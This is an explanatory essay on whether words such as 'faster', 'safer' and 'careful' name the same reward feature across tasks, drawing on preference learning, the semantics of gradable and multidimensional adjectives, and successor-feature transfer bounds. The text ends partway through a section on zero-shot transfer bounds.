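# Whether words such as "faster", "safer" and "careful" keep their meaning when reward functions share them across tasks

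## How a word comes to stand for part of a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. When a robot arm moves a cup, for example, a rule called the reward function gives the movement a score, and over many attempts training shifts the arm towards higher-scoring movements. Engineers often write reward functions by hand, but for many everyday tasks nobody can write a good one, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate them from what people do, choose or say.

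In some recent systems, a word or phrase stands for one part of the reward function. The system ties "faster" to a measurable difference between behaviours and reuses that part in the rewards for other tasks. A set of words used this way is a shared reward vocabulary. This reuse saves a lot of work if "faster" means the same thing in each task, but it is far from obvious that it does.

### Features and weights

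Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving to set out a form of reward that is still in common use. A driver trades off following distance against speed, distance from pedestrians, the number of lane changes and so on. Each of these, once measured, is a feature. Each feature has a weight, a number for how much it counts, and the reward is the weighted sum:

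r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

Here φ is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the products". If φ₁ is 1 when the car has just hit another car and 0 otherwise, w₁ should be a large negative number. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they said they could not confidently write down the weights for "driving well". Their method instead estimates a reward from an expert's driving.

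A trajectory τ is the step-by-step record of one whole attempt. Adding up the features over its steps gives a single list, φ(τ), for the whole trajectory. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study of robots that ask people about features their teaching left unclear, uses this same set-up. Its features may come from an engineer, a trained model, or a language model given a description of the task.

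In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) give non-experts a procedure for turning words into features. The designer lists the aims of a task, asks why each one matters until there is no more basic answer, and then looks for something measurable. For a car journey, "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" become fewer collisions and less discomfort for passengers, which in turn become peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and a passenger satisfaction score. The final features no longer contain the original words, only numbers that somebody thought were fair proxies for them in driving.

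If nobody has listed the features, a neural network can produce them by turning a trajectory into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another network can do the same for a sentence. A single number in an embedding may not correspond to anything a person could name. From here on, φ can be either a list of features chosen by a person or an embedding.

### Learning from choices

People who cannot state their weights can often say which of two attempts they prefer. The standard way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two steps. Give every item a positive strength p, and let the chance that a judge picks B over A be B's share of the total, p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)). Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, which lets scores take any value, and the formula becomes

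P(B preferred to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An option that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Adding ten points to everything changes no prediction, so choices between pairs carry no information about the overall level. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking alone too, which is why Shi and Knox search only for the direction of the weight vector. (Under Bradley–Terry the doubling does have one effect: the 73% becomes 88%, as if the judge had grown more consistent.)

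An annotator's choice between two attempts also doesn't show the reason for it. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026) describes a robot that has to move toast to a plate. In one attempt it picks the toast up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses a spatula and drops the toast. Annotators asked which attempt was better overall have to weigh one fault against the other, and their answers are noisy. They don't have to weigh the faults when asked which attempt was more hygienic.

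### A direction for a word

Suppose a system has an embedding φ for each behaviour and a vector ψ, of the same length, for each word. Behaviour B has more of what the word l names than behaviour A when

ψₗ · (φ_B − φ_A) > 0

The vector ψₗ is the word direction. The test is positive when the step from A to B goes along this direction and negative when it goes against it. If the only features are hand speed and how much the load shakes, the direction for "faster" is (1, 0), so shaking does not affect the test. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) used this test in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* to check a robot system that learns from remarks such as "move farther from the stove".

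A reward built from such words has the form

r(τ) = b₁(ψ₁ · φ(τ)) + b₂(ψ₂ · φ(τ)) + …

with one coefficient b per word. The arrow ψ settles what the word names. The coefficient b settles how much the task calls for it, and its sign settles whether more is good or bad. This is still a linear reward, with w equal to the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by its b. A shared vocabulary carries the arrows from task to task. Some designs carry the coefficients as well, and others fit them afresh.

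Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, state the reuse assumption explicitly. Their examples of reasons that recur across tasks are "avoids collisions" and "completes the task faster", and their method "reuses the same causal direction whenever tasks share semantics". A language model whose parameters stay fixed during training produces this direction from the reason alone, so "completes the task faster" gives the same vector for pushing a block and for picking one up. It is still in doubt whether the tasks share semantics in the sense the method needs.

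### Why designers want to reuse words

The most obvious reason to tie words to parts of a reward is to reduce the number of labels needed. *GIFT* (2026) notes that collecting data for every new environment burdens users, and if the direction for each word is already fixed, only a few coefficients remain to be learned. In Shi and Knox's method, the number of questions grows a little faster than the number of reward terms, so a reward with five words needs far fewer answers than one with five hundred free weights. Hwang and colleagues tested their reward model on a simulated pick-and-place task with no preference labels of its own. Training on other tasks with reasons made the model more accurate, though still far from reliable. It ranked 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

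Labels attached to words also take less time each to collect, because annotators can watch a pair of videos once and then judge it on several named qualities. In the experiments by Torne and colleagues, this made each label about 50% faster to collect. For the toast task, they collected 1,477 judgements under 41 different labels from 295 pairs.

Rewards made this way are easier to read. When the robot laid a table, the scores for the separate qualities moved at the moments when it put down a plate or a cup, while a reward trained on overall preferences jumped near the end, when it had completed no major step. They are also easier to steer. In a simulated peg task the demonstrations for the left peg were both fast and slow, and those for the right peg were all slow. The trained robot placed its part on the right peg faster than any demonstration had. So "speed" did carry over, though only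 from one peg to another for the same arm, which is about as small a change of task as one could arrange. (The system uses a network that reads the word together with the video, so it does not have to give each word a single arrow.)

People also hope to correct machines in ordinary speech. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared two ways of teaching someone to forage for mushrooms: instructions, which name one mushroom to pick, and descriptions, which give the value of a feature, such as blue being bad. In their simulations, instructions led to higher rewards when the learner was about to make a single choice, and descriptions did better as the learner faced more choices alone. With enough of those choices, a speaker free to use either kind used only descriptions. This is the best general argument for putting words into rewards, but it assumes that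 both sides know what the words mean and that those meanings are fixed, so "blue" refers to the same feature in every patch of forest.

### Naming and wanting

A phrase can correctly describe a difference that the user dislikes, as Yang and colleagues explicitly note. Their training data pair two trajectories with a phrase for how they differ, so "move faster" is correct whenever the later trajectory is quicker, even if everyone wants the robot to go slowly. The system treats the phrase as a preference only at a later stage, when a user watches the robot and says "move faster" as a complaint.

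*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that divides each message of advice into the features it is about and a sentiment towards them. For example, "I think Yellow is bad" becomes the feature yellow and a score of −16. The method then finds the feature weights that best account for the sentiments. The messages came from a game played by 104 pairs of people, in which one player collected coloured shapes and the other, the teacher, could see what the shapes were worth and sent advice. Much of what the teachers wrote named no feature. Messages like "good job" appeared in 63% of episodes, and descriptions in 34%.

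In the notation above, ψ represents naming and b represents wanting. A system can therefore pass every test of whether it understands "faster" and still misuse the word by adding its arrow to a reward with a plus sign.

### Four ways "faster" can change

In this example, a robot arm could carry a full cup in three ways. The numbers are invented. Speed is in metres per second, jolt is a score for how much the cup shakes, and the reward is b × speed − jolt.

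| Motion | Speed | Jolt | Near a patient person (b = 0.5) | Near a nervous person (b = −1) | Empty bench (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.80 | 0.70 |
| Quick | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.30 | −1.80 | 1.20 |

The arm first learns to hand the cup to someone sitting within reach, and then goes to work at an empty bench.

Suppose the person is patient and would like the cup a little sooner, but cares more about avoiding spills, so the slow motion is better. A system that reuses both the direction of that preference for speed and its coefficient at the bench also picks the slow motion there, and earns a reward of 0.30 when 1.20 was available. "Faster" meant hand speed in both tasks, and more speed was better in both, but how much it mattered differed, so this is a change of importance.

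A nervous person also chooses the slow motion, and the arm again crawls along the bench. This time the desirability of speed changed, because the person didn't want more speed in one task but did in the other. The two failures look identical from outside. Telling them apart requires offering the person two motions that shake the cup equally and differ only in speed. The patient person chooses the faster one, and the nervous person chooses the slower one.

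Now suppose the person asks only that the arm be fast enough, and that within arm's reach 0.4 metres per second counts as fast. The reward is a bonus of 1 for reaching that threshold, minus jolt. Medium scores 0.7, quick 0.2 and slow −0.1, so medium is chosen. At the bench nothing under 0.9 counts as fast, and the owner's scores put quick first. This is a change of standard, in which the quantity stays the same but a different amount of it counts as enough. A system that keeps the old threshold chooses medium at the bench, however large the bonus, because medium and quick both reach 0.4 and medium shakes the cup less. The comparative "faster" avoids the problem, since φ_B − φ_A contains no threshold. Plain "fast" always needs one, which is set by what linguists call a comparison class, the things against which the word is judged.

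A user who tells a coding assistant to "make it faster" may want a program that runs in less time or one that arrives sooner. Suppose program P arrives in 3 minutes and takes 40 seconds to run, Q arrives in 30 minutes and runs in 2 seconds, and R arrives in 30 minutes and takes 40 seconds to run. In either sense, "faster" refers to a quantity with a different dimension from the one it referred to for the arm.

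The effect of the arm's direction here depends on the features. If they are hand-made, all three programs score zero because a program has no hand speed, and the word has no effect. A learned embedding will give each program some score anyway. Suppose it places quick-running programs far along the direction, with Q at 0.9 and the other two at 0.2. With the bench's positive coefficient, the assistant produces Q, which suits someone with a job to run every night but is no use to someone with a demonstration in ten minutes. With the nervous person's coefficient of −1, it prefers slow programs. No coefficient can separate P from R, though the difference between them is all that matters to the person with the demonstration.

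A good enough embedding could solve part of this problem. If the network that embeds behaviour takes in the whole scene, it can learn to use the same vector for hand speed in arms and running time in programs. But it can't tell from a program whether "faster" refers to running time or delivery time, because that depends on the person asking.

### What new weights can and cannot repair

One remedy that needs little new data is to keep the arrows, collect a few choices in the new task and refit the coefficients. This corrects for a change in importance. It also corrects for a change in desirability if the method allows negative coefficients, which not every method does by default. Shi and Knox start by searching positive weights because they assume larger values are preferred, and they advise widening the range where that assumption fails.

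Changing the weights does not repair a change of standard, because the threshold is part of the feature. Someone has to change the threshold, or supply several features with different thresholds so that the weights can select one. In the bench example, if the weight on jolt can also change, the only way to rank the quick motion highest is to reward shaking the cup.

It also doesn't repair a change of dimension unless the new quantity already has its own entry. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) describe a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. If a person pushes the arm aside and the robot has no feature for distance to the laptop, no setting of its weights can explain the push. Their method can at least detect this. It computes the smallest push that would have changed the known features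 by the same amount, compares it with the person's push, and treats a large gap as a sign that the person had something else in mind. They also distinguish missing features from badly learned ones. For example, a robot trained with a vase standing on the laptop may have learned to avoid the vase. A missing feature has to be newly taught, while a badly learned one needs more varied examples.

Refitting without such a check can change the wrong weights. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports an online study in which participants corrected a robot arm's distance from a table, its distance from a person or the angle of its cup. The researchers varied which of these features the robot had. Methods that trusted every correction equally changed the weights on the features they had, even when the correction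 concerned one they lacked. Similarly, refitting a coding assistant on the choices of someone in a hurry could wrongly increase the weight on short programs, as if the person liked them.

The harm from leaving a quantity out of the features depends on how much of the reward it accounts for. Abbeel and Ng write the true reward as w · φ plus a leftover term that the features cannot express, and show that their learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the leftover's largest value. This guarantee is useful for an arm whose owner also cares slightly about noise, because the leftover is small. But delivery time is nearly the whole reward for the person waiting on the program, so the bound allows almost any loss.

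## What theories of word meaning predict about "safe", "fast" and "careful"

Someone who asks for a "faster" program may want one that runs faster or one that is delivered sooner. Linguists and philosophers of language have several accounts of how one word can cover both. Most of these accounts were not developed with machines in mind, but each implies something about which part of a word's meaning can stay the same across tasks, and so about whether a fixed word direction could work.

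### Adjectives that depend on a noun

Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) distinguishes predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative because "is a red book" splits into "is a book" and "is red". "Big" is attributive, meaning that it has to be understood together with its noun. If "is a big flea" split into "is a flea" and "is big", a big flea would be a big animal. In another of Geach's examples, one person can see that a distant object is red, a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, and together they know that it is a red car. Nobody can establish that something is a good car by pooling the separate facts that it is good and that it is a car.

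Geach argues that "good" has one meaning, even though the qualities that make a knife good do not make a stomach good. He compares it to "square of". The square of 2 is double 2 and the square of 3 is triple 3, so no single multiplier turns every number into its square. Yet "square of" has one meaning, and every number has a definite square. Similarly, "good" has a constant rule that takes a kind of thing and returns a description. A fixed word direction is more like the multiplier than the rule. If "safe" and "fast" are attributive, a system has to work out their directions afresh for each kind of task, though it may be able to do so from knowledge of the task alone.

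Geach's category of attributive adjectives is hard to use as a prediction because "big" and "good" fail to split for different reasons. Fleas and elephants can be compared in size, so only the cut-off for "big" moves between them, but good knives and good stomachs share no unit. "Attributive" therefore covers both a change of standard and a change of dimension, and a direction learned in one task survives only a change of standard. *Good and Evil* doesn't resolve this. *What Is an Attributive Adjective?* points out that Geach never explains what it means for a phrase to "split up logically". The thesis that "good" is attributive also faces apparent counterexamples, such as a person who thinks a nuclear missile is a bad thing but admits that it is an excellent missile. Danielsson defends the thesis against several objections in *On Geach on Good*.

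Two of Geach's other remarks bear on rewards. First, calling someone a good burglar describes the burglar but doesn't recommend him, unless the listener needs one. So even "good" can describe a quality without expressing a wish for it. Second, Geach thought the noun "event" too empty to set any standard. In his example, Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted to be worshipped, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was a good event. A reward function scores events, so if "safe" works like "good", a safety score for a trajectory means little until somebody says what the trajectory was an attempt to do.

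### Scales and thresholds

Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat adjectives such as "tall" and "expensive" as measurements. Each places things on a scale, which consists of a set of degrees, a dimension such as cost or speed, and an ordering. The plain adjective also needs a standard, which typically comes from the norm or average of a comparison class C. In simplified notation:

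"x is fast" is true when speed(x) > standard(C)

"x is faster than y" is true when speed(x) > speed(y)

The comparison class appears only in the line for "fast", because "faster" compares one object's degree with another's. Kennedy and McNally give the example of the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission but very expensive for a thing called "Pathfinder", a class that also includes mountain bikes, though its cost was the same in both comparisons. The theory thus predicts that the standard for "fast" changes between tasks while the meaning of "faster" stays the same, as long as both tasks use the same dimension. It also treats "taller" and "shorter" as opposite orderings of the same degrees. By that reasoning, the direction for "slower" is the negative of the direction for "faster".

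Comparisons can also test whether two uses of a word share a scale. A man can be as wide as he is tall, but it is odd to call him as wide as he is punctual, because width and punctuality have no common scale. Similarly, "the arm finished faster than the program did" makes sense because both took some amount of time, but "the arm's hand moves faster than the program runs" is much stranger. A reward vocabulary that ties "faster" to time until completion may therefore work across tasks where one tied to hand speed would not.

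"Safe" behaves differently from "fast". English speakers accept "completely safe" but find "completely dangerous" and "completely tall" odd. Kennedy and McNally take this as evidence that the scale for "safe" has a maximum. When an adjective's scale has a maximum, that maximum is often the standard for applying the adjective, whatever the comparison class. For example, a rod is straight only if it has no bend. If "safe" works this way, a treatment must carry no danger to count as safe, whichever hospital uses it. "It's completely safe, though you could make it safer" would then be a contradiction, as "totally straight, though you can make it straighter" is.

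People call things safe even when they carry some danger. Kennedy and McNally discuss similar cases, such as a "full" tank that takes a little more petrol and an "empty" theatre with a few people in it. They suggest that such remarks can be strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose, and that context determines how close they must be. This may preserve the theory, but it doesn't help a robot much, because the amount of danger that people accept still differs from task to task, whether one describes that as a moving threshold or as varying slack around a fixed one.

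Linear rewards also fit poorly at the top end of the scale for "safe". Suppose a robot's reward increases linearly with its distance from a hot stove. It gets more reward at four metres than at three, although nothing on the stove can reach it at either distance. The distance feature keeps growing after "safer" has stopped applying. Speed has no such upper end, so a linear reward suits "faster" better than it suits "safer".

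### Fast at what?

Pustejovsky (1995) derives the dimension from the noun's lexical entry, which records what a thing consists of, what distinguishes it from other things, what it is for and how it comes into being. "Fast" has a single sense and describes the activity the thing is for, so differences in interpretation come from the nouns. A fast car is fast to drive, a fast typist types fast, and a fast motorway is one on which cars travel fast.

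The same mechanism explains why "John began a novel" can mean that John began to read it or to write it. Reading is what novels are for, and writing is how they originate. "Mary began a dictionary" normally means that Mary began to compile it, since people consult dictionaries and rarely read them through. "Mary began a rock" is odd because a rock has neither a purpose nor a maker. A computer program's purpose is to run and its origin is being written, so "make it faster" could refer to its running time or to the time spent writing it. The theory predicts which readings are available, but the choice between them depends on context.

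This predicts that the quantity "fast" measures will change in an orderly way, depending on what the thing described is for. A system that knew each thing's purpose could often find the right quantity without collecting any new preferences, but it would have trouble with things that have several purposes. "Fast food" fits the rule poorly, since food is for eating and "fast" describes how quickly the kitchen prepares it, though a defender could call it a fixed phrase that people learn whole.

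### Safe from what, and for whom?

Fauconnier and Turner (2002), in *Conceptual Blending and the Mind's Hidden Complexities*, argue that "safe" in "safe child", "safe beach" and "safe shovel" prompts the listener to imagine a danger that suits the noun and the occasion, and to understand that the danger is absent. They deny that the word assigns a property to the child, the beach or the shovel. In the imagined danger, the child is the victim, the beach is where the harm happens, and the shovel is the instrument. On another occasion, "safe shovel" can mean that nobody can steal the shovel.

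Fauconnier and Turner (2003), in *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning*, describe how a listener interprets "safe". The listener combines the present situation with a general frame of danger to imagine a scene in which something comes to harm. The difference between that scene and the real one becomes the property "safe". When "dolphin-safe" appears on a can of tuna, dolphins are the possible victims. When it describes human divers who search for mines while dolphins protect them, dolphins are the guards. In "dolphin-safe goldfish", they would be predators. Fauconnier and Turner therefore go further than Geach or Pustejovsky, because their examples show that the noun isn't enough to fix the meaning.

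"Safer" can even mean more of a physical feature in one task and less of it in another. A safer medicine cupboard is harder for a child to open, while a safer fire exit is easier to open. People want more safety in both cases. But to a learner whose only feature is the force needed to open a door, it would look as if they had stopped wanting safety, and the learner could try to correct its reward by giving safety a negative coefficient.

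This account is weak because it rules out very little. Fauconnier and Turner allow for strong defaults but give no rule for computing them. There may also be a more stable quantity behind "safe", such as the expected harm to whoever is at risk. A direction for expected harm could carry over from cupboards to fire exits, but the system would then have to estimate who could be hurt and how in each task, which is most of the work that reuse was meant to save.

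### Several dimensions at once

"Long" can describe a rope or a meeting, but nobody uses it for length in space and time together. For that reason, according to a summary of Sassoon's *A Typology of Multidimensional Adjectives* (2013), it isn't a truly multidimensional adjective. "Healthy" is, because it covers blood pressure, infections and many other things at once. By this criterion, "fast" seems to be like "long", since it describes one quantity at a time, and "safe" seems to be like "healthy".

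Sassoon's *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy* proposes that a positive adjective with several dimensions, such as "safe", requires success in every relevant respect, while its opposite requires only one failure. If "dangerous" means "not safe", the rule for "dangerous" follows logically from the rule for "safe", because denying that something is safe in every respect means saying that it is unsafe in at least one.

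The evidence comes from phrases with "except". "Everyone is happy except Dan" is natural and "someone is happy except Dan" is not, so an adjective that sounds natural with "except" has an implicit "every" in its meaning. On a seven-point scale of naturalness, "safe except for ..." averaged 3.79 and "dangerous except for ..." averaged 2.07. Adding "not" reversed the order, with "not safe except for ..." at 2.41 and "not dangerous except for ..." at 3.28. This is the predicted pattern, but "safe" shows it rather weakly, since "clean except for ..." scored 6.62. The implicit "every" can also be closer to "most", since many participants called a man healthy who had failed one of three medical tests. These results offer another explanation of "completely safe", which may mean safe in all respects rather than at the top of a single scale.

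An "every" cannot in general be written as a weighted sum. Take three motions with invented scores for safety from burns and safety from collisions, where 0.6 is enough on each:

| Motion | Burns | Collisions | Safe in every respect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | No |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| C | 0.4 | 1.0 | No |

For a linear reward to rank B above A, the weights must satisfy 0.25w₂ > 0.35w₁. To rank B above C, they must satisfy 0.25w₁ > 0.35w₂. Adding these gives 0.25(w₁ + w₂) > 0.35(w₁ + w₂), which is possible only when w₁ + w₂ is negative. Both weights must then be negative, so the only linear rewards that put the safe motion first are ones that penalise safety. A linear reward over these two features therefore fails to capture "safe" even within a single kitchen, where the task doesn't change.

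"Safer" doesn't require cut-offs, but its meaning still depends on how the different respects of safety are combined. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden call a rule for combining them an aggregation function, and compare it with the rules that turn many people's preferences into one ranking. They argue that a context often permits several such rules. Suppose Bill has a stronger skeleton than Suzy and a mediocre heart, and Suzy's heart improves in tiny steps from worse than Bill's to far better. There is no clear point at which Suzy becomes at least as healthy as Bill. Some philosophers conclude that for such pairs neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of them is, but that it can be vague which.

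The same argument applies to "safer", which covers several harms whose relative importance can change between tasks. Burns may matter most in a kitchen and collisions in a corridor. If a system stores "safer" as a single vector that combines the two in fixed proportions, refitting the word's coefficient can only raise or lower the weight of both together. Separate vectors for "less likely to burn" and "less likely to collide" would let the system change their relative weights.

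### Careful movements and careful people

An analysis that goes back to the philosopher Donald Davidson treats many adverbs as descriptions of events. "The arm carried the cup carefully" means that there was an event, that it was a carrying of the cup by the arm, and that it was careful. Schwarzschild's *Measure Phrases as Modifiers of Adjectives* applies the idea to phrases such as "five feet" in "five feet tall". The event analysis is the most encouraging theory for a shared vocabulary if careful carrying and careful driving share a property, because a trajectory records an event and the property might have a direction.

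Davidson saw the same difficulty for "slowly" that Geach had raised. A swimmer's crossing of the Channel may be slow for a crossing and fast for a swim, although the crossing and the swim are one event. "Carefully" has the same problem, because eggs need more care than bricks. A worse problem is that "carefully" can describe at least three things. A surgeon who cuts carefully makes steady, controlled movements. A careful proofreader pays attention and may hardly move. Someone who carefully leaves a door unlocked does it on purpose, so that a friend can get in, and need not turn the handle gently.

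A trajectory shows how a robot moved, and sometimes what it attended to, if the record includes where the camera pointed or how often the robot stopped to check. Intention may leave no trace in a single attempt. Suppose two drivers pass a row of parked cars at the same speed and the same distance, one watching for children and the other reading a message. Their cars trace identical paths, so any features computed from the paths are identical too, and the test ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) gives zero. The drivers would behave differently if a child stepped out. "Careful" in this sense describes what a driver would do across many situations, so a reward for it has to compare behaviour across those situations instead of scoring one journey.

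### How to tell the kinds of variation apart

Homonymy, polysemy, context-sensitivity and vagueness can all make a word's meaning look unstable, and they call for different remedies. Pustejovsky distinguishes homonymy, in which unrelated meanings share a word by accident, from polysemy, in which the meanings are related. One test is whether a person who knows one meaning could work out the other. Someone who knows what a fast car is can easily guess what a fast motorway is, but not that a fast dye is one that doesn't run. The test concerns what speakers can work out now, because the car and dye senses do share a history. A system ought to store homonyms as separate words, but it might learn a rule for related senses.

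The usual test for polysemy is to use a word once in two senses and see whether the sentence sounds like a joke, as in "she broke her leg and the news". Another is to see whether the word can be affirmed and denied of the same thing without contradiction, as in "It's a fast program, but it wasn't fast to write". The first test misses some cases. In *Generative Lexicon*, Pustejovsky gives the examples of buying a book, which concerns a physical object, and disagreeing with a book, which concerns its contents. Yet "John bought the book and disagreed with it" sounds normal. A sentence that sounds normal is therefore weak evidence that a word names a single quantity.

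A test for context-sensitivity keeps the object and the word's sense fixed and changes the conversation. If "this tortoise is fast" goes from true to false, the next step is to state what the context had supplied, as in "fast for a tortoise", which should keep its truth value in every conversation. The comparative helps to separate standards from dimensions. If two people disagree over whether a program is fast but agree on which of any two programs is faster, they probably have different standards. If they also disagree about which is faster, they may be measuring different things.

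A word like "fast" is still vague after its sense and comparison class have been fixed. In *Vagueness and linguistics*, van Rooij describes vague words as tolerant, meaning that they are insensitive to small changes in the things they describe. If a fast-moving arm is slowed by a thousandth of a metre per second at a time, no single step seems to make its motion stop being fast, though enough of them do. A word can be equally vague in two tasks and still have the same direction in both. Vagueness makes people's answers noisy near a threshold, and engineers who need a sharp threshold have to choose one.

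### Is there a stable core?

Philosophers disagree about how much of this variation belongs to meaning. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), argue that only a short list of expressions, such as "I", "here" and "that", change their content with context. On their view, "The beach is safe" has the same minimal content whoever utters it, and speakers use that content to convey many other things. One of their arguments is that a listener who hears the sentence can tell someone elsewhere "she said that the beach is safe", and the report seems true even if the two conversations concern different dangers. They also argue that any reason for adding "fast" to the list would apply to almost every word, leaving no principled place to stop.

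Contextualists such as Charles Travis and François Recanati accept that context affects almost every word. In Travis's best-known example, Pia paints the reddish leaves of a maple green. Her statement "the leaves are green" is true when she says it to a photographer who wants green leaves, but false when she says it to a botanist who wants green leaves for a study of their chemistry. The leaves, the paint and the ordinary meaning of "green" are the same in both cases. Fauconnier and Turner follow Travis here, noting that a red pencil may have red paint, leave a red mark, carry a smear of lipstick, or be used to record the activities of a team dressed in red. A contextualist can reply to the argument from reporting that such reports are loose. Repeating a tortoise breeder's "it's fast" to someone buying a racehorse, without mentioning tortoises, would badly mislead the buyer.

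Some theories take an intermediate position. Kennedy and McNally argue that context supplies a comparison class for some adjectives but not others. Del Pinal proposes that words carry information beyond what determines the things they apply to, and that rules of composition can add some of this information to a phrase's meaning under certain conditions. The proposal aims to explain how word meanings can be flexible without being unlimited.

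The dispute matters less for reward functions than one might expect. If Cappelen and Lepore are right, the constant core of "fast" may contain too little to score anything, since it doesn't determine which speed would satisfy the person speaking. A fixed direction may still work even if Travis is right, provided it is used across tasks in which people have similar purposes. On either view, the painted leaves pose the same problem as the program that could be "faster" in two senses, because the photographer and the botanist are looking at the same tree and differ only in their purposes.

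### The predictions compared

Nearly all of these accounts concern what a word describes, so they give little reason to expect the desirability of what it describes to change from one task to another. Evidence for such a change has to come from what people want. The table shows what each account implies for "safe", "fast" and "careful", including any of these words that the original work did not discuss.

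| Account | "Faster" | "Safer" | "Careful" | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geach | Standard or dimension changes with the kind of thing | The same | The activity decides what counts as care | People judge safety or speed just as well without knowing what kind of task they are watching |
| Kennedy and McNally | No change while the dimension is the same; "fast" gets a new standard | No change, up to the top of the scale | New standard; "more careful" stays stable | A new comparison class reverses "faster" judgements although the dimension is the same |
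| Pustejovsky | Dimension changes with the thing's purpose | Dimension follows the dangers of normal use | Dimension follows the activity | People settle on a quantity unrelated to the thing's purpose or origin |
| Fauconnier and Turner | Dimension can change even with the same noun | Dimension changes with who is at risk, and can reverse on a physical feature | Dimension depends on the harm to be avoided | One fixed physical measurement tracks "safer" across different victims and hazards |
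| Sassoon; D'Ambrosio and Hedden | Little change while one quantity is in play | The relevant respects and their relative importance change | The same, if care has several respects | One weighted sum, with the same weights, fits "safer" in every task |
| Adverbs as descriptions of events | Standard changes with the description of the event | "More safely" names a property that events share | No change of dimension if careful events share a property | People rate identical motions differently once they learn what the agent was attending to or trying to do |
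| Cappelen and Lepore | Core constant; what speakers convey with it changes | The same | The same | Reports that repeat the word in a new context come out false, not merely misleading |
| Travis and Recanati | Any change, if the speaker's purpose changes | The same | The same | People apply the word alike whatever purpose the speaker has |

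## The mathematics of carrying a reward from one task to another

Theories of word meaning predict when "faster" or "safer" will name a different quantity, but not how much damage the difference does to a system that ignores it. Reinforcement learning theory can quantify that damage. Reusing a word's learned direction in feature space is safe under three conditions. The old features must be able to express the new task's reward, and the old data must have left only one direction that fits. Any remaining angle between the old direction and the right one must also be harmless for every behaviour the system could choose, including extreme ones it was never shown.

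### When only the weights change

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the environment. Reinforcement learning usually scores a policy by adding up its rewards over time, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) studied what an agent can reuse when its tasks share an environment and a list of features φ, and differ only in the weights w on those features.

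Their method stores features instead of rewards. For each policy, the agent learns the discounted sum of features it can expect after taking action a in state s:

μ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

These sums are the policy's successor features. (Barreto and colleagues write them as ψ, but ψ already stands for a word direction here.) Because the reward at each step is w · φ, the policy's total reward is w · μ(s, a). When the weights change, the agent can calculate the new value of each old policy without trying it again. If the arm with the full cup has stored the speed and jolt of its slow, medium and quick motions, it needs only the new weights to find that the quick motion is best at the empty bench.

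The agent can also combine old policies. In each state it computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. Apart from estimation errors, this does at least as well as the best stored policy. In one test, an agent using this method collected three kinds of object in four rooms across 250 tasks, with new values between −1 and 1 for each kind in every task. It earned more than twice as much reward on average as a method that reused whole policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. Objects could go from valuable to harmful between tasks, so the method can handle changes in whether an object is desirable as well as in how much it matters.

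In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) train one agent on many versions of a reward by multiplying each component by a random factor between a quarter and four. Because the factors are always positive, this variant prepares the agent for changes in a component's importance, but not for a component that people stop wanting.

### Where a shifted feature enters the bound

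Suppose the agent already has the best policies for weights w₁, …, wₙ and now faces a task with weights w. Barreto and colleagues prove that its loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest old weights + ε)

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector and ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of value. With γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 20. If φ_max is 1, the estimates are exact and the nearest old weights are 0.05 away, the agent loses at most 1. If w has length 1, no policy can earn more than 10, so this is a useful guarantee.

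A feature that has changed its meaning appears nowhere in this formula, because the theorem assumes that φ is the same in every task. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption that φ expresses the new reward r exactly. Their bound has the form

loss ≤ C₁ × distance to the nearest old weights + C₂ × ‖r − φ · w‖ + C₃ × error in the successor features

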